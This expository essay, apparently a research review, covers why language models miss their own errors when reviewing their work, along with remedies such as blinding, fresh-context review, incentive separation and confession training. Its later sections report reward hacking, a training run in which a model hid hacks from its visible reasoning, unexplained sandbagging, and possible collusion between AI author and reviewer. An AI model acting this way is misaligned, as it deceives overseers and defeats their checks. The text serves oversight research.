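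A knowledge gap could produce much of the same pattern, because a strong model's few errors tend to be on questions where a wrong answer is very convincing. The 86% harmful share is also an average over seven opponents. It was only 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small, but 100% against the other five, which were smaller or older models. Perhaps the weaker models had reached the right answer by luck or explained it badly. The matched-error control helps because it keeps the right answer the same and changes only the wrong one. In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun, it accounted for 34 of the 54 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B on maths.

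Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared how often a judge preferred its own answers with how often a panel of three strong outside models preferred them. The judge's rate exceeded the panel's by 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, but by only 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The apparent conflict with the finding about stronger models arises because this excess is averaged over all of a judge's answers, while the harmful share covers only its errors. A larger model can be more likely to prefer its own answer when that answer is wrong, and still do less harm overall because it makes fewer errors.

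The groups also disagree about whether a judge should write out its reasoning before it votes. For Qwen2.5-7B on maths, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this cut the harmful share from 56.9% to 19.3%. When Roytburg and colleagues tried it with the same model and problems, the probability of a vote for its own wrong answer fell only from 49.7% to 46.6%, and the part of that probability left after the control rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points.

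Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the benefit is inconsistent. Their detailed results are somewhat more favorable, since the remainder was lower with written reasoning in 11 of 15 combinations of model and task. But the comparison is loose because the number of errors can differ widely between the two conditions. Qwen2.5-7B on maths, for example, had 29 errors without reasoning and 148 with it. The two research teams also scored judgments differently. Chen, Wei and colleagues let judges declare a tie, and also recorded a tie when a judge switched its vote after the answers changed places. Reasoning would therefore have lowered the harmful share even if it only made judges less decisive.

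Results from models trained to reason are also inconclusive. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested two built on the same base model as an ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The ordinary model's excess over the panel was 2.6 points, while the reasoning models' were 4.8 and 0.6.

Reasoning may help a judge catch errors in anyone's work, which raises d and leaves r unchanged. So even a real fall in the harmful share wouldn't show that reasoning reduces favoritism. Catching more errors would still be useful, but the judge would also still need a remedy for distortion.

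### Having every model judge every model's errors

*Verification Mirage*, the audit of medical image questions, made a much wider comparison. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets, and each then judged every wrong answer that any of the six had given. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. Each judgment took place in a fresh context, and the prompt didn't identify the model that had given the answer.

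When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. They weren't much better than chance at telling right answers from wrong. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) was between 52% and 60%, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Verification Mirage* used the full set of judgments to calculate its odds ratios of 2.32 to 8.53 for a model accepting its own errors. Odds are the probability of acceptance divided by the probability of rejection, so an odds ratio of 8.53 doesn't mean that acceptance is 8.53 times as likely. If a reviewer accepts half of the comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts 70% of its own, and 8.53 means it accepts 90%.

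To see how a shared knowledge gap raises these odds, suppose a model mistakes a harmless shadow on an X-ray for a fracture. It answers "fracture," and accepts that answer when it checks. If another model wrongly answers "tumor," the first model rejects it because it doesn't see a tumor. But the first model might also accept its own answers because their wording is familiar. The odds ratios can't separate these explanations, because both apply when a model reviews its own answers.

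The researchers tried to narrow this down with a smaller set of 1,200 answers, half of them right. The reviewers favored both their own right and wrong answers, but the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger, on average, for wrong answers. If the reviewers were favoring familiar wording, the preference should be about equal for right and wrong answers. Shared beliefs should matter more for wrong answers, because two models can disagree when both are wrong but not when both are right. The difference therefore suggests shared gaps, but only weakly, because it was clear in just three of the six models. The prompt had also asked for concise answers, which left little room for style.

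A cleaner test would vary the claim and its wording separately. Suppose that the reviewer's own wrong answer was "fracture":

| Wrong answer shown to the reviewer | If it shares the gap | If it favors familiar style |
|---|---|---|
| Its own claim in its own wording | Accepts | Accepts |
| Its own claim in another model's wording | Accepts | Rejects more often |
| A different wrong claim in its own wording | Rejects more often | Accepts |

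Roytburg and colleagues ran something close to the comparison between the first two rows. They used only replacement answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's, so only the explanation and wording differed. Eight of 11 judges showed no preference for their own version, but Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B favored theirs by 13.5, 11.8 and 7.9 percentage points, respectively. Agreement with the wrong result can't fully explain those three preferences. Style may have contributed, or the judges may have judged their own reasoning more convincing.

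Chen, Wang and colleagues changed only the wording of the answers, by having another model rewrite both in the same style. The excess for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, so style seems to matter a good deal in some cases. But these were open-ended requests, where a judge has less evidence to work with than it does for a maths problem or a faulty program.

### Solving the problem again without seeing the answer

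In candidate-hidden re-solving, the researcher gives the model the original problem in a fresh context, without the proposed answer, and compares the new answer with the old one. Because the model doesn't see the old answer, it can't be lenient toward it. In the customer-list story, the researcher would ask the model to write the function again from the same instructions. If the new version also relies on sorted rows, the mistake comes from how the model understands the problem, not from authorship or the influence of the first draft.

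In *Verification Mirage*, the models gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. When the researchers rescored a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct, while 75.7% repeated the error and 16.0% contained a different error or were unclear. Hiding the answer therefore gave these models little chance of catching their mistakes.

Repetition is only a rough sign of missing knowledge. A model that receives the same prompt with no randomness in its output will tend to repeat itself whatever it knows. A researcher can make repetition more informative by varying the wording of the problem or sampling several answers. A correction can also be luck. On yes-or-no questions, any change from a wrong answer gives the right one, and the models corrected 13.9% of their errors on these questions, compared with 7.3% on open questions.

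Solving can also be harder than checking. A model that can't solve an equation may still be able to substitute a proposed solution and see that it doesn't fit. Re-solving would then give too low a value for d. This matters less for a question such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, because checking the answer means looking for the same thing again.

The models accepted more wrong answers when re-solving replaced ordinary checking. When they accepted any answer that matched their new one, they accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% under ordinary checking. Re-solving worked better as a second check on answers that the reviewer had already accepted. On one dataset, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72.5% to 64.9%, but raised the share of right answers rejected from 14.8% to 18.7%.

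Not every false acceptance comes from a false belief. The researchers took 255 cases in which Phi-4, one of the six models, had accepted an answer that differed from its own blind answer, and proposed the blind answer instead. Phi-4 accepted this answer too in 73.3% of the cases, including 63 of the 68 where one answer was "yes" and the other "no." A reviewer that accepts both answers has no settled view of the question. Its readiness to agree lowers d, but teaching it more about X-rays might not help.

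A direct test for missing knowledge is to supply the missing fact and see whether the model's verdict changes. In another experiment from the audit, five models judged statements about where a marked region lay on a scan, such as whether its center was left or right of the middle. They gave a correct verdict in 48.3% of attempts with no extra help, 57.3% when given the coordinate that settled the question, and 44.3% when given a true but irrelevant coordinate. The relevant fact helped, so part of the problem was missing information. But the models often failed to use that fact. Even when they had it and gave a clear verdict, they were right only 60.4% of the time.

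### Why another round of checking adds little

If one check misses an error, a developer might ask the same model to check again. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from this. Let G be the proposed answer, T whether it is correct, and A₁ to A_k the verdicts from k rounds of checking. Z describes the model's blind spots, the kinds of problem on which it tends to fail both as author and as reviewer. Then

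**I(T; A₁, …, A_k | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)**

where I(T; X | G) is the amount that X reveals about whether the answer is correct, for someone who already has the answer. However many verdicts the developer collects, together they reveal no more than a description of the blind spots would. The proof assumes that, once the answer and the blind spots are fixed, the verdicts carry no further information about correctness.

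A simple example shows the danger. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that its reviewer accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. After one acceptance, the chance that the answer is right is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%

If the reviewer accepts wrong answers because they fall in its knowledge gap, it will accept the same ones every time. After five acceptances, the chance that the answer is right is still 67%. Someone who treats the five acceptances as independent evidence would put that chance at 97%, because a wrong answer would pass five independent checks only once in 32 tries.

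*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* goes too far in concluding that several such checks can provide no more information than one. Its bound applies to what all the checks can reveal together, and a single check may reveal much less. A second check can therefore help when a reviewer sometimes misses a bug it is able to catch, but repeated checks can't supply knowledge that is missing from all of them.

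In *Verification Mirage*, a majority vote over nine checks by the same model still accepted about 76% of wrong answers on two of the datasets. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the model's output, so the nine checks had little room to differ and the result is weaker evidence than it seems. A five-round experiment is more informative. After each check, the model received the verdict and explanation and answered again. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, perhaps partly because the prompt asked for a "corrected answer" even when the reviewer had approved the last one. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the reviewer's approval. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

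Stopping at the first approval makes repeated checking even riskier, because each round gives the reviewer another chance to approve the same error. The bound no longer applies once a check uses evidence from outside the model, such as the result of running the customer-list function on unsorted rows.

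## Hiding who wrote the work

If a model has the knowledge to catch an error but is too lenient toward its own work, a developer can try hiding who wrote it. This is authorship blinding. It has three forms, which remove different signs of authorship:

| Form of blinding | Sign it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping labels | Statements such as "you wrote this" | Place in the conversation, style | Almost none |
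| Moving the work to a fresh context | The model's own turn and the exchange that produced the work | Style, and any label inside the work | The reviewer loses the request, the constraints and the reasons for earlier choices |
| Disguising style | Familiar wording, layout or coding habits | The ideas, including the mistaken ones | Extra work, and a risk that the rewriting adds or removes an error |

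Developers can easily overlook that a fresh context may leave out information the reviewer needs. Suppose the customer-list function has to keep duplicate entries because the billing department needs them. A reviewer who never saw that request may flag the duplicates as a bug, or approve a version that wrongly deletes them. The developer can copy the request into the new conversation, but copying the whole old conversation would defeat the purpose, because it may also contain the author's assurance that the library call sorts its rows, and the reviewer may believe it.

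Removing labels is easy enough to do routinely, but ordinary text contains other clues to who wrote it. Chae and colleagues' story elements had neither labels nor individual style, and self-preference disappeared after they controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary text. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, and two outside models picked out pairs of answers of about equal quality. Each of the 20 then compared its own unlabeled answers with the others'. Eight favored their own answers, nine favored the others', and three had no clear preference.

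LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders of presentation in 74.1% of pairs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.3%. Their baselines, from pairs written by other models, were 43.4% and 42.2%. These baselines don't account for a general preference, such as for long answers, that a judge's own answers happen to satisfy. Even so, hiding the author may not always make a reviewer stricter. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 undervalues answers because they are its own, better blinding would make it more lenient.

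### Recognition or familiarity

In 2024, researchers offered two explanations of why a judge might favor its own unlabeled text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They showed pairs of news summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and asked each model in separate prompts which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%.

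The better a version of a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Judges on average slightly preferred the summaries from before training, so the training hadn't simply improved them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, followed the same trend. Panickssery and colleagues saw these results as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes the preference. They suggested paraphrasing a model's text to prevent recognition and measuring whether the preference weakened.

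In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that models prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text's words, as it usually can with its own text. In conversations that people had already judged, four of six open models favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When perplexity was similar, four of the six treated their own answers about the same as other models' answers.

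GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in that study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexity values, so they couldn't test their explanation on the most biased judge.

The explanations predict different effects from blinding. If recognition is the cause, anything that stops the model from recognizing its own text should help, even if the text stays easy to predict. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name won't help, and the text itself must become less predictable. In that case, the model would also be lenient toward anyone else who writes the way it does.

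Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations by having judge models decide whether programs would pass particular tests. Their self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing programs, divided by its rate for failing programs from unrelated models, so 1 means no self-preference. Among the programs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio across nine open models was still 1.48, which familiarity can't easily explain. The ratio was 1.88 when judges identified their own programs as theirs and 0.72 when they didn't.

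These results favor recognition as the explanation for the leniency, but a judge's agreement with a program's approach could cause it both to identify the program as its own and to be lenient. Moreover, the low-perplexity ratio on a test of instruction following was 0.94, which is what we would expect if familiarity caused the leniency.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran the kind of experiment that Panickssery and colleagues had suggested. Five models answered 2,086 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 4,200 words, and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then acted as a judge. It received the passage, the question and two unlabeled answers with their reasons, and chose between them. Mahbub and Feng used only pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They presented each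 pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

In the cases that matter most, where the judge's own answer was the wrong one, Mahbub and Feng also asked the judge, in a separate context, which answer it had written. The correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't establish that recognizing its own answer causes the judge to prefer it. A judge that believes option B is right has reason both to prefer the answer that gives B and to guess that it wrote that answer.

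Mahbub and Feng then had an outside model replace two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms. The judges recognized their answers less often, and chose the right answer more often when their own was wrong. Results for four additional judges give an idea of the size of the effect:

| Judge | Right verdicts when its own answer was wrong: before | After | Recognition of its own answers: before | After |
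|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

A gain of three to seven percentage points is good for changing two words, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mistral Small improved the most even though it had rarely recognized its own answers before the change, so recognition probably doesn't explain its improvement. Familiarity may explain it better, since an unexpected synonym tends to make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

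The synonyms might also have made the answers worse. Mahbub and Feng tested this by giving the same pairs, before and after the change, to judges that had written neither answer. These judges' preferences shifted significantly less. Thirty human raters also compared 500 answers with their altered versions and found no difference in quality. The synonyms therefore mainly affected the judgments of the model that had written the original.

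Blinding can also lead a judge to reject its own answer when that answer is right. When Mahbub and Feng counted both kinds of case, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.35% for Llama 3.1 8B. But it fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, and Mistral Small, despite its improvement in the table, became 0.26% less accurate. For these two judges, the synonyms reduced the preference for their own answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

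Missing knowledge probably accounts for some of the errors too. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the original setup with their matched-error control, only one of three judges still favored itself.

Mahbub and Feng also restyled code, which is closer to the customer-list case. They had an outside model rewrite solutions by two Llama models in a different style, then discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output no longer matched the original's. Without this check, a rewrite that fixed a bug would make the reviewer look worse than it is.

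After the change of style, the judge's accuracy rose or stayed the same against every competing model when its own solution was the faulty one. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B's share of correct verdicts rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its recognition of its own code barely changed, from 13.6% to 14.3%. Figures for single opponents are rough, but here too a change of style helped without making the author harder to recognize.

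### Why the preference came back

Replacing two words with synonyms leaves most of a text's style intact. For a more thorough disguise, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Whether self-preference comes from recognition or familiarity, this should weaken it further, because style would no longer set the judge's own answer apart. Instead, the judges identified their own answers more often than before and chose their own wrong answers more often.

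Mahbub and Feng argue that, with no difference in style left, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. It had picked option B when it answered the question and still rated B as correct, so it preferred the answer that gave B and identified that answer as its own. The paraphrasing may also have contributed, since a judge could weaken an argument it disagrees with when rewriting it.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested style against belief by pairing the judge's wrong option with the competitor's reason, and the competitor's right option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the right option, even though it contradicted their original answer, while the two weaker models became less likely to choose it. Something about the stronger models' own writing could therefore outweigh their earlier choice, although it may have been the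 argument as much as the style.

A judge that chooses the answer it agrees with has a shared knowledge gap, so even perfect blinding can't raise its catch rate above d. Mahbub and Feng similarly conclude that completely eliminating self-preference would require a judge whose verdicts don't depend on what it believes is correct.

A developer should therefore judge blinding by how many real errors the reviewer catches and how many false alarms it raises, rather than by whether self-preference disappears. The result also suggests having an outside model do any rewriting, so that the final style isn't the reviewer's own.

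### Reviewing in a fresh session

Starting a new conversation is easier than disguising style. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested how much it helps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each had five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, making 360 reviews.

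Song scored the reviews by precision (the share of the reviewer's complaints that matched a planted error), recall (the share of planted errors it found), and F1, which combines the two:

| Condition | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
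| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The first version of the study reported that a fresh session beat all the alternatives. Song later narrowed that claim after finding that 92% of the descriptions in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The table leaves that run out. Without it, the fresh session leads a single same-session review by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The fresh session found slightly fewer of the planted errors and led only because it made fewer complaints that matched no planted error. The only clear result is that a review in a fresh session was better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004).

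Even a clear lead for the fresh session wouldn't have isolated the effect of authorship. The fresh session also removed the original request and the whole earlier conversation, which may be distracting simply because it is long. The model also reviewed in Korean in the old session and mostly in English in the fresh one. Song's scoring compared the complaints with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have scored the English reviews too low.

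Khullar and colleagues found a much clearer benefit from a fresh context when models rated their own patches. This may be because Song's errors were planted in separate sessions, so the model reviewing in the old session hadn't made them there and was less likely to defend them.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reanalyzed the same reviews to compare which errors each had found. Of the errors found by either review in a pair, both had found an average of 52.2% when the two reviews were from fresh sessions, and 59.9% when one was from a fresh session and the other from the same session. Changing the session therefore made no visible difference to which errors the model found. If recall in the fresh session is a rough estimate of d, perfect blinding would still have left about 73 of every 100 planted errors uncaught.

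Withholding the request did no obvious harm in these experiments. Song also had three models from other developers review the work with and without the request. Leaving it out changed their F1 scores by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 points, but Song didn't test whether these changes could be due to chance. Many of the planted errors, such as wrong numbers and contradictions, were visible in the work itself, so the results provide little evidence about faults that only the request would reveal, like the deleted duplicates in the customer list.

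### Double-blind review among people

Song likens the fresh session to scientific peer review, in which researchers judge work they didn't do. In double-blind review, the reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of hiding authors' names on papers submitted to a computer science conference. Each paper went to two reviewers who could see the names and two who couldn't. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities, and 2.10 for papers from top companies.

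In that experiment, the reviewers were judging other people's papers, and blinding protected against bias from those people's reputations. The result doesn't show whether hiding the author makes people stricter with their own work. Trouche and colleagues' disguised arguments are a closer human parallel to self-review. The closest parallel to the conference result is a language model swayed by another model's name. Chae and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI judges from several companies gave text higher scores when it was labeled "Claude." Removing labels prevents that bias too.

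Unlike a fresh session with the same model, peer review also brings in someone who may know something the author doesn't.

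## Separating incentives and preventing collusion

Hiding the author from a reviewer helps when the verdict depends on who seems to have written the work. But a reviewer that gains from approval still has an incentive to pass mistakes, whether they are its own or another author's.

A human auditor's gain is usually money, while a model's is reward during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt (the score is the reward), and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The model keeps the habits this scoring built up when it later reviews a pull request, even though it receives no reward for the review and needn't want anything.

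Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on whole tasks. The agent writes a function, reviews it and submits it, and an automatic test decides the reward. If the test misses some bugs, the agent earns as much for approving a function with such a bug as for approving a sound one. Objecting to the buggy function takes extra work and earns no extra reward, so over many tasks, training can favor approval.

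Such a habit is easy to mistake for ignorance. The reviewer approves the customer-list function whether the function appears to be its own or a stranger's, just as it would if it believed that the library call sorted its rows. The detection rate d is supposed to describe a review with nothing at stake, but a habit from training persists when a researcher removes the stakes. The measured d is therefore too low, and the developer may pay to supply knowledge that the reviewer already has.

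Incentive separation means arranging rewards so that the reviewer gains nothing when the work is approved. The best evidence that it can work comes from a field experiment with human auditors.

### Auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

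- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

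Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at factories outside the reform, so they could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks found that 59% of factories exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the auditors' reports showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. The reform cut that gap by 23 points, or 81%.

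About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reform group. The dirtiest factories seem to have made most of the reductions, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty factories outside the reform account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

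### Whether the same auditors changed

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. This let Duflo and colleagues separate the effect of incentives from any effect of the reform attracting better auditors. When they compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reform factories. The difference was 15 points without this adjustment, so a change in which firms did the work can't explain the result.

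A stricter test is whether the same firm's readings also came closer to the backchecks, and the evidence for that is weaker. The reform raised auditors' readings relative to the backchecks by 0.21 standard deviations overall and by 0.15 within firms, but the within-firm estimate could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Dirtier factories are unlikely to explain the higher reports, though, because the backchecks found the reform factories slightly cleaner, if anything.

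Working with the same firms holds competence roughly fixed, but not knowledge. Factories outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. An auditor who never samples the chimney doesn't know that the factory is over the limit, and so can't be concealing it in the usual sense. The reform's higher fee covered the measurements, and its other changes gave auditors a reason to take them and report the results. The reform therefore probably raised both d and r in the catch rate, and the 81% can't be credited to honesty alone.

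The study also can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them as a package. Reported pollution at the reform factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But that is a comparison over time rather than between randomly chosen groups, and the auditors had already been reporting higher readings in the first year.

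The parts probably depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but not backchecked could still take side payments from factories. Backchecks without random assignment would leave auditors with a reason to please the clients who might rehire them. More checking may also achieve little by itself. The companion report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives a preliminary result from a separate test that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly.

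A simple calculation shows why removing the gain makes checking more effective. Suppose that approval brings the reviewer a gain G, that someone rechecks a share b of its approvals, and that it loses L for each approved error that a recheck finds. If the reviewer puts the probability of an error at q, and an objection brings it neither gain nor loss, it does better to object when

**b × q × L > G**

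If the recheck rate is 20% and the reviewer is sure about an error, L has to be more than five times G. If G is zero, any penalty is enough. Training on these rewards pushes a model's behavior in the same direction even if the model never does this calculation.

Each part of the Gujarat reform has a rough counterpart for models:

| In Gujarat | For a model that reviews code | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
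| Random assignment | Software picks the reviewer at random from a pool | The author choosing a lenient reviewer |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The reviewer's reward doesn't depend on approval, and it has the time and computing budget to check properly | Gains from approval, and approval without checking |
| Random backchecks | A person or a stronger process re-examines some verdicts | Careless or false reports going unnoticed |
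| Accuracy bonus | The reviewer earns reward when its verdict matches what later turns out to be true | Indifference between right and wrong verdicts |

The comparison works less well for the effect on pollution. Factories polluted less because bad reports could bring penalties. A model that writes code will improve in response to stricter reviews only if the reviews affect its training or send its work back for repair.

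### Rewarding an honest report

A developer can give the same model one reward for its work and an unrelated one for telling the truth about that work. This goes further than rewarding a reviewer separately from the author. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes this method, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

The model first answers a request as usual. A further message then prompts it to write a "confession," in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on the task can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

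In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so it isn't enough to work out the reporting rate r, the share of violations the model reported. The same 4.4% would mean that one violation in ten went unconfessed if the model broke its instructions in 44% of cases, but half if it did so in only 8.8%.

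A grader that scores confessions can be fooled, just like one that scores answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty can still be the easiest way to a high score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so faking gives the higher expected score. When the model then has to report what it did, a lie may again succeed half the time. But an honest model only has to point to the trick, and the grader can check one specific claim much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If the grader accepts honest admissions more than half the time, honesty gives the higher expected score.

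OpenAI tested this on word-count tasks like the letter, using a deliberately weak grader for both answers and confessions. The model learned to trick the grader with its answers. Over the same period, its confessions became more accurate, until it was admitting nearly every failure. This result supports the argument, but the setting favors it because a false word count is easy to demonstrate once somebody points it out, while a subtle design flaw might not be.

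Confession training is almost the opposite of blinding, because the model has the whole conversation in context, including its own answer, which is identified as its own. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their code more leniently under roughly those conditions, so the finding that a suitable reward can still produce frank reports is encouraging. But OpenAI mostly tested for broken instructions and deliberate shortcuts, so its results don't show that the training would make a model stricter about an ordinary bug. Barak and colleagues also leave open whether a model confesses more accurately about its own conversations than about another model's, which an authorship swap could test.

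OpenAI describes its confession experiments as small and the evidence as preliminary. Confessions report bad behavior but don't prevent it, and their fixed format may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In a later comparison of confessions before and after training, Barak and colleagues found that training generally made the model more likely to acknowledge bad behavior as a failure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

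### Penalizing admissions by accident

Developers can also weaken honest reporting without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

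During training, language associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The overall rise in hacking accounts for 26 of the roughly 35 additional unmentioned hacks, and the other 9 match the fall in mentioned hacks.

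In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding flaws in the scoring.

The Google run and the confession experiments used different models and tasks, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but their results are consistent. OpenAI got more admissions by rewarding them, while Google penalized something close to an admission and got fewer. A developer who lowers an agent's reward whenever its self-review reports a bug also risks getting fewer reports, because the agent can avoid the penalty by reporting fewer bugs instead of writing fewer. Confessions could lose their value in the same way if a developer later used them to reduce the reward for the original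 work.

### Collusion

In all these cases, one model's behavior changes because of its own rewards. Collusion requires an author and a reviewer to act together to get bad work approved. A Gujarat factory and an auditor would be colluding if they agreed on the contents of a report before any measurement. A model that rates its own patch too generously usually isn't colluding, and Khullar and colleagues found such leniency in models that were very unlikely to be scheming.

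Work approved through collusion may look the same as work approved through unplanned leniency, but collusion depends on what each party expects from the other. A colluding author relies on the reviewer's silence, and a colluding reviewer expects something in return or shares the author's goal. Unplanned leniency doesn't depend on such expectations, so it should persist when the reviewer doesn't expect to meet the author again and has nothing to gain from approval. Collusion based on an exchange of favors should become less common under those conditions. Two copies of one model are harder to judge because they may pass each other's errors out of shared habits, without any agreement.

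Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the best-known argument that people can prevent collusion between AI systems, even very capable ones. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler adapts that argument, using elementary game theory to ask what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. Drexler concludes that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided," and that people could therefore use superintelligent systems to work on AI safety.

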